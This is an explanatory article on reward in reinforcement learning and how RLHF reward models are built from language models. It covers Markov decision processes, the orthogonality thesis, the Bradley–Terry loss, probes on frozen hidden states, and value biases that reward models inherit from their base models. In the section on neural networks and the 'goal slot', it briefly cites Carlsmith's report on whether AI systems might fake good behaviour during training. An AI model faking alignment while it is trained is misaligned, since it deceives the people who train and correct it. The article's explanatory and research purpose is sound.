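# Learned reward models and whether reward is still an independent input

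## Reward as a separate input in the classical picture

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical score called reward. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. In the standard theory, the reward comes from outside the agent. An engineer writes a rule that turns situations into numbers, and the agent has to learn how its environment works and act accordingly. Decision theory, the older study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, similarly separates what an agent believes from what it wants.

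Many current systems fit that description badly. Developers train chatbots against a reward model, a neural network that starts out as a language model and scores answers in place of a hand-written rule. Some planning agents predict their reward from the same internal numbers they use to predict everything else. Researchers disagree about whether goals are still separate from knowledge in such systems. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that the separation applies to language models at all, since they absorb human values and knowledge from the same text. Judging that claim requires knowing what the separation was, and the classical theory contains several versions of it.

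### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, which has five parts (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states, the situations the agent can be in.
- A is the set of actions.
- T is the transition function. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s.
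- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and fixes how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. At every step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy, π, is its rule for picking actions. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯, and the value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Textbooks as recent as Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still use this notation.

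Reward and value are easy to confuse, and much of what follows depends on keeping them apart. If the policy picks action a in state s, then

V(s) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. R enters as a plain number. V depends on R, on T and on the policy all at once. In chess the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything before the end, so a crushing position in the middle of a game has a reward of zero and a value close to one.

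*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the environments that researchers use, includes this division in its definitions. The environment fixes the laws of the world and the agent's possible actions, and a task adds a goal. One environment can support infinitely many tasks because the reward can vary without limit. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) likewise uses the reward signal to define the agent's goal. It also lists a model of the environment as an optional component. A "model-free" agent never estimates T and instead learns by trial which actions lead to reward.

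### Beliefs and utilities

Decision theory has a formula of the same shape. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where o runs over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o, a measure of how strongly the agent prefers it. P carries the beliefs and U carries the wants.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5 and leaving it 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it is worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it, although the forecast is the same. Both sets of utilities rank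 the outcomes in the same order, so the sizes of the gaps matter too. Changing the probability can also reverse the decision. With the original utilities and a 0.4 chance of rain, leaving the umbrella is worth 6 and taking it is still worth 5.

*Supposition and Choice* (Collins, 1996) uses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's terms for these two routes. A change in expected value is doxastic if it comes from a change in P, and valuational if it comes from a change in the underlying measure of value. The distinction assumes that we can tell which of the two changed, which is not always straightforward even in decision theory. In Jeffrey's version of the theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the permitted rescalings change probability and utility together, so the same preferences can fit more than one combination of the two.

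### A corridor with three cells

In a simple example, an agent can move left or right along a corridor of three cells, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Each step in the leftmost cell earns a reward of 1, and steps in the other cells earn nothing. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that reaches the left cell should stay there by pushing against the wall, which gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The middle cell is one step away, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the right cell is worth 8.1. The table gives these values and those for two changes.

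| Situation | Value of left cell | Value of middle cell | Value of right cell | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward in the left cell | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | always left |
| Reward in the right cell | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | always right |
| Reward in the left cell, no way from middle to left | 10 | 0 | 0 | stay left if already there; otherwise nothing helps |

Moving the reward from one end to the other reverses the best policy in every cell, even though T stays the same and the agent has no belief to revise. Blocking the passage changes T but not R, and the value of the middle cell drops from 9 to 0. In Collins's terms, moving the reward is a valuational change, and the blockage is a doxastic one once the agent learns of it.

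Behaviour alone may not reveal which kind of change has taken place. Suppose the reward is on the left, but the agent wrongly believes that somebody has swapped its two controls. It will press "right" to go left and so walk to the right, exactly like an agent with correct beliefs and a reward on the right. The two agents behave differently only when they learn, because the mistaken one notices where it has ended up, corrects its belief about the controls and turns round.

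### How much a single number can hold

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. If he is right, R can express any goal, so no part of an agent's aims needs to be specified elsewhere.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals have to meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) finds one such condition, an axiom of additivity. Preferences that obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice under risk but not this one cannot be expressed as a plain sum of rewards, and need an extra signal called a reward multiplier. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a different limit.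 A single number makes every pair of outcomes comparable, so an agent for which the two ends of the corridor cannot be compared has no reward function.

On one reading, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* points out that if a "goal" is just some fixed behaviour, a designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the prescribed action and −1 otherwise. In the corridor, that means +1 for every move to the left. This works, but the designer must already know which way to go and puts that knowledge into the reward. So even a hand-written reward can contain a lot of knowledge about the world. Designers are usually advised to avoid this, for example by rewarding a chess agent for winning and not for capturing pieces, because an agent rewarded for captures may collect them and lose the game. That advice is good practice, but nothing in the mathematics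 enforces it.

### Where the agent ends

To say that reward comes "from the environment", one has to define the boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and his co-author Andrew Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This usually includes a robot's motors and sensors, and an animal's muscles and skeleton. Rewards presumably arise inside the body of the animal or robot, but they also count as external because they define the task, and an agent that could set them at will would no longer have a task to solve.

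The test is whether the agent has control, not whether it has knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions and still face a hard problem, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. There is also no single correct place to draw the boundary between agent and environment. A robot may contain a high-level decision-maker whose choices are part of the environment for a lower-level one, and the value functions depend on where the theorist draws the boundary.

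"External" in this sense is a rather weak property. A neural network that runs on the same computer as the policy and uses everything it has learned about the world to produce a score counts as external, as long as the policy cannot rewrite it. The stronger idea, that a person decides what the reward is, comes from ordinary practice. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the user as defining the reward function to encourage some desired behaviour.

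### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) extended the separation to all possible minds. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include an extremely capable machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

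The thesis resembles David Hume's view that belief alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom accepts Hume's view as support but does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He grants that a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. A footnote adds that although the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine the goal one wants.

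The thesis is harder to defend for some agent designs than for others. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls it "trivially true" for an agent whose program contains an explicit utility function, since one could replace that function with another. The corridor agent is such a case. He treats agents without a clear and separate utility function, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans, as harder cases. For these he argues only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist, provided the goal is not too complex to handle and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He explicitly leaves aside whether a single agent could change its goals freely over time.

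### Neural networks and the goal slot

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It converts its input, such as a passage of text, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. Training consists of running the network on examples, measuring its error and adjusting all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is commonly called stochastic gradient descent.

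The list of numbers at a given layer is the network's representation of the input. Researchers often find that it contains information the network was not trained to output. For example, they may be able to read the topic or tone of a passage from the middle layers of a network trained only to predict words. A head is a small final layer that turns a representation into one kind of output, such as a probability for each possible next word, or a single score. Several heads can share one representation.

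Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on broad data. For a language model, this mostly means predicting the next piece of text in an enormous amount of writing. Fine-tuning continues training from the resulting weights on a smaller, more specific set of examples, changing the network's behaviour while keeping most of what it has learned.

People who discuss the goals of trained networks tend to picture a separate reward component, although nothing in such a network is labelled R. Carlsmith describes this picture explicitly in a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training. It splits the AI's cognition into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes a world model, a capacity for instrumental reasoning and other abilities. Training that changes the goal alters what is in the slot, and the same engine smoothly turns to the new goal. Carlsmith calls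 this clean goal-directedness. He contrasts it with a messy kind, in which behaviour comes from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires that nobody can easily sort into goals and beliefs. He thinks it is very much an open question how far real networks will have the clean structure.

### Four senses of independence

"Goals are independent of knowledge" can mean at least four different things, and the corridor is enough to pull them apart.

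Calling reward a *separate argument* means that a calculation takes knowledge and reward as two inputs. A planner for the corridor computes a policy from T and R, and anyone can give it a different R. Although the problem still has two inputs, a model-free agent in the same corridor learns a single table of Q values that combines the location of the reward with the layout of the cells.

*Free combination* is the claim that any knowledge can go with any reward. The orthogonality thesis is a version of it, with intelligence in place of knowledge. Free combination does not require reward to be a separate input. With two actions in three cells there are eight possible fixed policies, and one could build eight machines that each follow a written list of moves and contain no reward. For any reward on the three cells, one of the eight is the best. Making reward a separate input also does not guarantee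 free combination. If the planner's states record only the agent's position, nobody can give it the goal of standing wherever a lamp is lit, because R can depend only on differences that S contains. An agent has to know enough to represent its goal, which is close to Bostrom's proviso about memory.

*Stability under learning* means that the reward stays the same when the agent learns facts. Whether it holds can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose the reward is 1 for standing on a battery charger and 0 otherwise, and the agent believes with probability 0.8 that the charger is in the left cell and with probability 0.2 that it is in the right. Being in the left cell then has an expected reward of 0.8, which falls to 0 if the agent learns that the charger is on the right. But the reward for "being in the left cell with the charger there" stays at 1. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*,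 Bradley and List (2009) make the general point that, in the standard picture of belief and desire, an agent's desire for a completely specific outcome does not depend on its beliefs, whereas its desire for anything coarser is an average over the specific cases, weighted by belief.

An agent might also learn about what is good. The philosopher David Lewis examined the thesis that to desire p is to believe that p is desirable, so that U(p) = P(p°), where p° stands for "p is desirable". He also required that learning p leave the desire for p unchanged. If both conditions hold before and after learning, then P(p° | p) must equal P(p°), so whether p is true can have no bearing on whether p is good. Ordinary learning breaks this equality. For example, an agent that learns that p and p° are not both true must lower P(p° | p) to zero, while P(p°) can stay above zero. Lewis concluded that the thesis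 fails except in trivial cases. Bradley and List answer that it survives if each possible world is described as a pair, a factual state and an evaluative state, and the probability of the pair is the product of the two separate probabilities. Learning a plain fact then doesn't change any belief about what is good. Where facts and values are correlated, they see no reason to expect desires to stay fixed. This seems right, since a person who discovers what a policy does to its victims may well think worse of it. Their independence condition makes stability under learning precise, and an agent whose evidence about the good is mixed with its evidence about the facts will generally not meet it.

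*Outside supply* concerns where the content of the reward comes from. Economists tend not to separate it from stability. According to Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, rational choice theory usually takes preferences to be "fixed and exogenously given", though these are two separate properties. Suppose the corridor agent's own program tosses a coin once, on the first day, to decide which end gives the reward. The reward is then fixed, though no outsider chose it. If an engineer instead reads the agent's map every evening and moves the reward to whichever end the agent knows less well, the reward comes entirely from outside but changes with what the agent learns. Sutton and Barto's boundary does little to settle where a reward comes from, since it counts the coin-tossing agent's reward as external as long as the policy cannot toss the coin again. Reward models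 are a mixed case because people supply the comparisons and a pretrained network supplies much of what turns them into a score.

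## How a reward model is built from a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to turn people's comparisons into a reward for a language model. It starts from a base model, which pretraining has taught to continue any text, and has four steps:

1. Developers gather prompts, let a language model write two or more answers to each, and pay people to pick the better answer.
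2. They take a copy of the language model, remove the layer that predicts words and attach a head that outputs a single number. This copy is the reward model, and its output r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x.
3. They adjust the reward model until the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones people rejected.
4. They train another copy, the policy, to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as.

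People are too slow to score every answer used in training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained each policy on two million answers but used at most 60,000 human labels per task.

### From robot clips to chatbots

The first reward models of this kind did not use a language model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between pairs of video clips a second or two long. Their reward model for the robots had two layers of 64 units, and the one for Atari had four small image-processing layers followed by one more layer. Neither started from a pretrained network, so each had to learn from the comparisons both how to tell clips apart and which clips were good. The team also blanked out the score display in the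 Atari games, because a network that could read the score could have trivially inferred the reward.

A few thousand human choices, such as which of two story endings is more cheerful, are far too few to teach a reward model English grammar. Ziegler and colleagues therefore built their reward model on GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, "since the reward model needs to understand language". With 5,000 comparisons, they trained a policy whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

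*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred summaries from its 1.3-billion-weight policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a wide range of instructions, and the resulting InstructGPT models set the pattern for later chatbots.

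### The scalar head

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as having two parts. The backbone turns the text so far into a representation h of d numbers, also called a hidden state. The unembedding matrix then turns h into one score for every token (a word or piece of a word), and these scores become the probabilities for the next token. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, d is 1,280 and there are 50,257 tokens. The matrix has a row of 1,280 numbers for each token, or about 64 million in all.

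A reward model keeps the backbone and replaces the matrix with a single row, w:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ⋯ + w_d h_d.

h(x, y) is usually the representation at the last token, because by then the network has processed the prompt and the whole answer. Stiennon and colleagues initialized w randomly, so the reward model's scores are arbitrary before training, even though its backbone already encodes a great deal about language.

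In the version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, the reward head has 1,280 weights, or about one in 600,000. The share is smaller in larger models.

The design has changed little since. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) builds its reward model by adding a linear layer on the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion weights. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which accompanies an open set of human comparisons, does the same with the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents a family of open reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The best of them scores 97.8% on RewardBench, a common test of whether a reward model ranks the better answer higher, and 86.5% on the harder *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

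A newer alternative, the generative reward model, has no scalar head. It writes a critique of the answer and then gives a score in words. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that this approach failed with Llama 3.3 and worked only with a model that reasons before it responds.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

People supply choices and the head produces scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). A network can output any number, including negative ones, so one sets p = eʳ. Dividing top and bottom by p_A then gives

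P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) = 0.5, σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−2) = 0.12. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

To fit the model, one looks for the weights that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If y⁺ is the preferred answer in a pair and y⁻ the rejected one, the model gives that choice the probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Treating the choices as independent, one multiplies these probabilities over all N pairs. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum:

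loss = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss for a pair is −log σ(d), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. It is log 2, about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and falls towards zero as d grows. Its slope is −(1 − σ(d)), so each pair changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently have almost no effect.

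*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this formula is ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward, and that using it does not commit anyone to the view that human values are a single number. Developers adapt the formula freely. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine answers at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

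The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. A reward of 3 for a poem and 2 for a recipe therefore does not mean that the poem is better, and no particular score separates good answers from bad ones. Developers usually set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. The choice does no harm in policy training, because the policy has to answer whichever prompt it receives, and adding the same constant to every answer's score does not change which answer is best.

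### One label worked through

Suppose the backbone produces only two numbers per answer. Answer A has h_A = (2, 1), answer B has h_B = (1, 3), and the current head is w = (1, −0.5). Then

- r_A = 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5,
- r_B = 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5,
- P(A over B) = σ(2) = 0.88.

Now a labeller picks B. The model gave that choice a probability of only 0.12, so the push is strong. Gradient descent moves w in the direction h_B − h_A = (−1, 2), by the step size times 0.88. With a step size of 0.5 the new head is

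w = (1, −0.5) + 0.5 × 0.88 × (−1, 2) ≈ (0.56, 0.38).

A still scores 1.5, B now scores 1.7, and B wins with probability σ(0.2) = 0.55.

The label also changes the scores of answers that nobody has compared. Suppose the first number measures how confident an answer sounds and the second how well it cites its sources, although real features are rarely this easy to interpret. A hesitant but well-sourced answer at (0, 2) rises from −1 to 0.76, while a confident but poorly sourced one at (3, 0) falls from 3 to 1.68. The labeller said only that B was better than A, and may have preferred it for its spelling, but the features determined how that choice affected the score of every other answer.

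Razin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for full-sized reward models. They analysed how the score of one answer changes when training raises the score of another, and found that the effect depends mainly on the hidden representations of the two answers and much less on whether the answers share the same words. When training raises the score of a preferred answer, the score of a paraphrase tends to rise too if the backbone represents the two similarly.

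### Training the policy under a KL penalty

Policy training fits the Markov decision process, though in an unusual way. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and an action adds one token. The reward comes once, when the answer is complete, and Stiennon and colleagues use a discount factor of 1. The transition function T appends the chosen token to the text. In the corridor, knowing the world meant knowing T, but here T is trivial, so any information the system has about medicine or French must be in the policy or the reward model.

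The policy π does not simply maximise r. If ρ is the model it started as, training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, ρ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. In practice the developers subtract β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) from the reward of each answer. If the policy has raised an answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the logarithm is 3.9, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.39 points of reward. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The objective has an exact solution, in which the reward reweights the starting model's probabilities.

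The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score. In the story experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, and asked people to judge only the style of a continuation. Part of the goal therefore came from GPT-2's estimate of how a story is likely to continue, through the term β log ρ(y | x), rather than from human comparisons.

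The reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains. Then r is a separate argument of the calculation and external in Sutton and Barto's sense. The boundary is less sharp in what Ziegler and colleagues call the online version, where people kept labelling the policy's newest answers and the team refitted the reward model 19 times during training. This resembles the engineer who moves the corridor reward after reading the agent's map, except that the team refitted the model to keep its scores accurate for the answers the policy had learned to write.

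The training algorithm also needs a value function for unfinished answers. Stiennon and colleagues, and later Ouyang and colleagues, started the value network from the reward model's weights, so the two networks begin as copies.

### Training the head or the whole network

The worked example changed only w. Developers who train the whole network also adjust the backbone, so the features change too. If the two answers' features could be moved directly, by the same rule and with the same step size, h_B would become (1.44, 2.78) and h_A would become (1.56, 1.22). B would then win with probability 0.63, compared with 0.55 with the new head alone. In a real network, training cannot change one answer's features in isolation, because it changes weights that every text passes through, which shifts other answers' features too.

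Training only the head takes less compute than training the whole network. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) calls this frozen backbone training. It is also known as linear probing, and the head as a probe. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss is convex when the features are fixed. With a fixed quadratic penalty on large weights, there is exactly one best head, and gradient descent finds it from any starting point. The features, the comparisons and the training settings then determine the reward, and the random initial values of w don't affect it. Training the whole network does not guarantee this.

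However, a frozen backbone limits which rewards are possible. If two answers have the same representation, every w gives them the same score, just as the corridor planner could not reward standing near a lit lamp when its states left out the lamp. A linear head also can't express some preferences between answers with different representations. If a third answer C is halfway between A and B, at (1.5, 2), its score is always the average of theirs, so no linear head can score C above both, although a person might well prefer the compromise. A nonlinear head can score C highest, and so can a linear head if the backbone is trained too.

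Most large reward models are trained by updating all of the base model's weights, but only lightly. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and a single pass through the comparisons, and longer training did not improve the result. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a new method of policy training, uses a learning rate a hundred times larger, but for a small head on a frozen network. Light training of the whole network probably leaves most of what the base model learned in place.

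### Rewards read from frozen hidden states

If a head on a frozen backbone can predict which answer people prefer, the information it needs was in the base model before anyone collected preference comparisons. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested this.

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained probes on the internal states of a frozen model with 2.6 billion weights, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between two chatbot replies. On 8,000 pairs not used in training, a linear probe picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, and a small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%. Guessing would have given 50% and always picking the longer reply gave 51.8%, so length alone does not explain the probes' accuracy.

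These figures replace much higher ones in the first version of Kirin's paper, which reported 95.2% for a nonlinear evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe. In testing, the evaluator always saw the preferred reply first, and it had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin swapped the order, the evaluator's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%, and averaging over both orders gives 64.7%. The linear probe was tested on examples from its own training pairs.

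In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) found about the same accuracy on HH-RLHF with other models, including some that had received only pretraining. On Nectar, another set of comparisons, the best probes exceeded 75%. A probe on Llama 2, which was released four months before Nectar, reached 78.3%, so the base models had not simply memorised the Nectar labels.

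The two authors argue that around 60% accuracy on HH-RLHF is close to the ceiling, since human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. The ceiling seems to be higher, since Kirin's nonlinear probe already exceeds 63%. If two annotators each match a common judgement about 75% of the time and err independently, they will agree on about 63% of pairs, but a perfect predictor of the common judgement could reach about 75% accuracy.

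When asked directly which of two replies was better, the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen 3 was right about half the time on all three data sets, no better than chance. A linear probe on the same model, trained on 500 labels, scored 57.7%, 75.3% and 62.1%. A network's hidden states can thus encode something about what people prefer that its answers don't reflect, and a few hundred labels can turn that information into a reward.

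Whether unfreezing the backbone helps depends on the data. With the same 500 labels, Galatolo and Beloucif also trained a classifier that adjusted the network itself through small added matrices. It did slightly worse than the probe on HH-RLHF, about five points worse on UltraFeedback and ten points better on Nectar. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, which reads images as well as text. On 15,000 curated preference pairs, unfreezing the backbone raised accuracy by 11 points, from barely above chance to 61.3%.

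Li and colleagues trained only a head on a frozen model, using a different kind of comparison, and it did about as well as full training. They took captions from the web and changed one detail in each, so that "two brown horses beside a red fence" became "two brown horses beside a blue fence". They trained the head to score the original above the altered copy, and no person labelled any pair. For the 2-billion-weight model, they trained just 2,048 numbers. With the 32-billion-weight model, the head chose correctly on 72.4% of VL-RewardBench, a test built from preference judgements about images, compared with 65.8% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. The head worked best when it read a layer well below the top, and in one full run, reading the better layer instead of the last one added 5.8 points.

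Correctness is easier to read from a model's hidden states than preference. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) could tell from almost any layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, with about 80% accuracy, whether its solution to a maths problem was right. They then trained a linear reward model with about 270,000 weights on correctness labels and used it to pick the best of 64 solutions. Its picks were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 53.4% for a conventional reward model with 7.5 billion weights and 47.2% for a single solution with no selection. Because this reward measures correctness, the result shows little about human taste, but it does show that something close to a plain fact about the answer can serve as a reward with hardly any further computation.

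Researchers also train policies against rewards of this kind. *OR Else* added a head of about a million weights to a frozen 1-billion-weight Llama model and fitted it to 8,000 pairs. The resulting reward model ranked only 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly, and it supplied the reward for every policy in the study. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used five small networks on frozen representations, fitted to 19,000 human preferences. In both studies, all the features used to compute the reward came from a language model that had not been trained on the comparisons.

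The same features can support quite different rewards. Li and colleagues split their altered captions into those whose change another image model could easily detect and those whose change it could hardly detect. They trained one head on the comparisons from each group and kept everything else the same. The two heads were almost equally accurate on a general benchmark, at 59.7% and 60.3%. But one scored 72.0% at spotting invented details and 63.4% on reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%.

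### What comes from outside and what comes from the base model

| Ingredient | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Choices between answers | labellers |
| Instructions for choosing | developers |
| Loss, training settings and the layer to read | developers |
| Answers to compare | mostly the language model and its later versions |
| Features h(x, y) | the base model, with changes if the whole network trains |
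| Reference point for the KL penalty | the base model, often after fine-tuning on human examples |

A single sentence in the labellers' instructions can change the goal an agent is trained towards. For the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues told labellers to favour clips in which the agent passed as many cars as possible. In a second version, they asked for clips in which it stayed level with the other cars. Omissions have effects too. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccurate and repetitive summaries but did not mention copying, and their policy for news articles ended up copying whole sentences 98% of the time. When a user asked for something harmful, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in the training comparisons, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model.

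The human choices contain little information. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts with at most nine answers each. A ranking of nine answers without ties carries about 18.5 bits, so all the rankings together hold at most about 76 kilobytes. The reward model they trained has 6 billion weights, and nearly everything it can distinguish in a text must come from elsewhere, mainly pretraining.

Yet the head's few kilobytes of weights can reverse the reward. For a linear head with weights w on frozen features, the loss of w on reversed labels equals the loss of −w on the original labels. If every labeller had chosen the other answer, the best head would therefore have been the negative of the original best head, while the language model's features and knowledge would have stayed the same.

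## What the base model contributes to the reward

Two different language models trained on the same comparisons can become reward models that differ by more than a constant for each prompt, because the reward also depends on how the base model represents text. Suppose a labeller prefers one recipe to another, and in both base models the preferred recipe's features minus the rejected one's are (1, 0). Starting from w = (0, 0) with a step size of 1, one step of gradient descent moves both reward heads to (0.5, 0), and both now rank the recipes as the labeller did. Suppose also that the first base model represents the word "freedom" as (2, 1) and "love" as (1, 2), and the second has these representations swapped. The first then gives a reward of 1 to "freedom" and 0.5 to "love", while the second gives the higher reward to "love", although nobody compared the two words.

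Researchers have found much the same thing in full-sized reward models, and with these very words.

### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search. (This is Brian Christian, not the Paul Christiano of the robot experiments.) A reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That is about 128,000 answers for a reward model built from Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built from Google's Gemma 2. Because the search covers every token, it finds the true highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

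The team searched ten open reward models with good results on RewardBench, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. One developer had trained two of them, one from each base, on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while the Llama-based one scored "freedom" highest at 3.36, followed by "LOVE" in capitals at 3.25. The lowest scores differed even more, going to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model and mostly to scraps of computer code in the Llama-based one. The paper suggests that the Gemma-based model's low scores reflect training for harmlessness and the Llama-based model's reflect training for helpfulness. Since the comparisons were the same, the base model seems a likelier explanation.

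In the follow-up *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) attribute 27% of the variance in how differently the ten models rank tokens to the base model. That figure probably overstates the base model's own effect, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion weights and the best RewardBench ranks of the ten, while the Llama-based ones have 3 or 8 billion weights. When Christian and colleagues entered base model, developer, size and RewardBench rank into one regression in 2025, rank accounted for most of the variance. The best-fitting version kept the base model, but with a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.69 for rank.

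### Agency and communion

The 2026 study replaced impressions about "freedom" and "love" with word lists. Psychologists use "agency" for concerns with individual goals and "communion" for concerns with relationships. A validated dictionary known as the Big Two lists words for each, such as "success", "ability" and "freedom" for agency and "love", "family" and "friendship" for communion. Christian and colleagues scored the dictionary's nouns with the same ten reward models, using 54 wordings of two questions. Half the prompts ask for the best thing and half for the worst, and they vary the adjective ("greatest", "best", "most good"), the scope ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and the request for a short answer.

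On the "best thing" prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were moderate, with group averages 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If the rankings follow a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group beats a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. Both groups still favoured communion words at the top of the list. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

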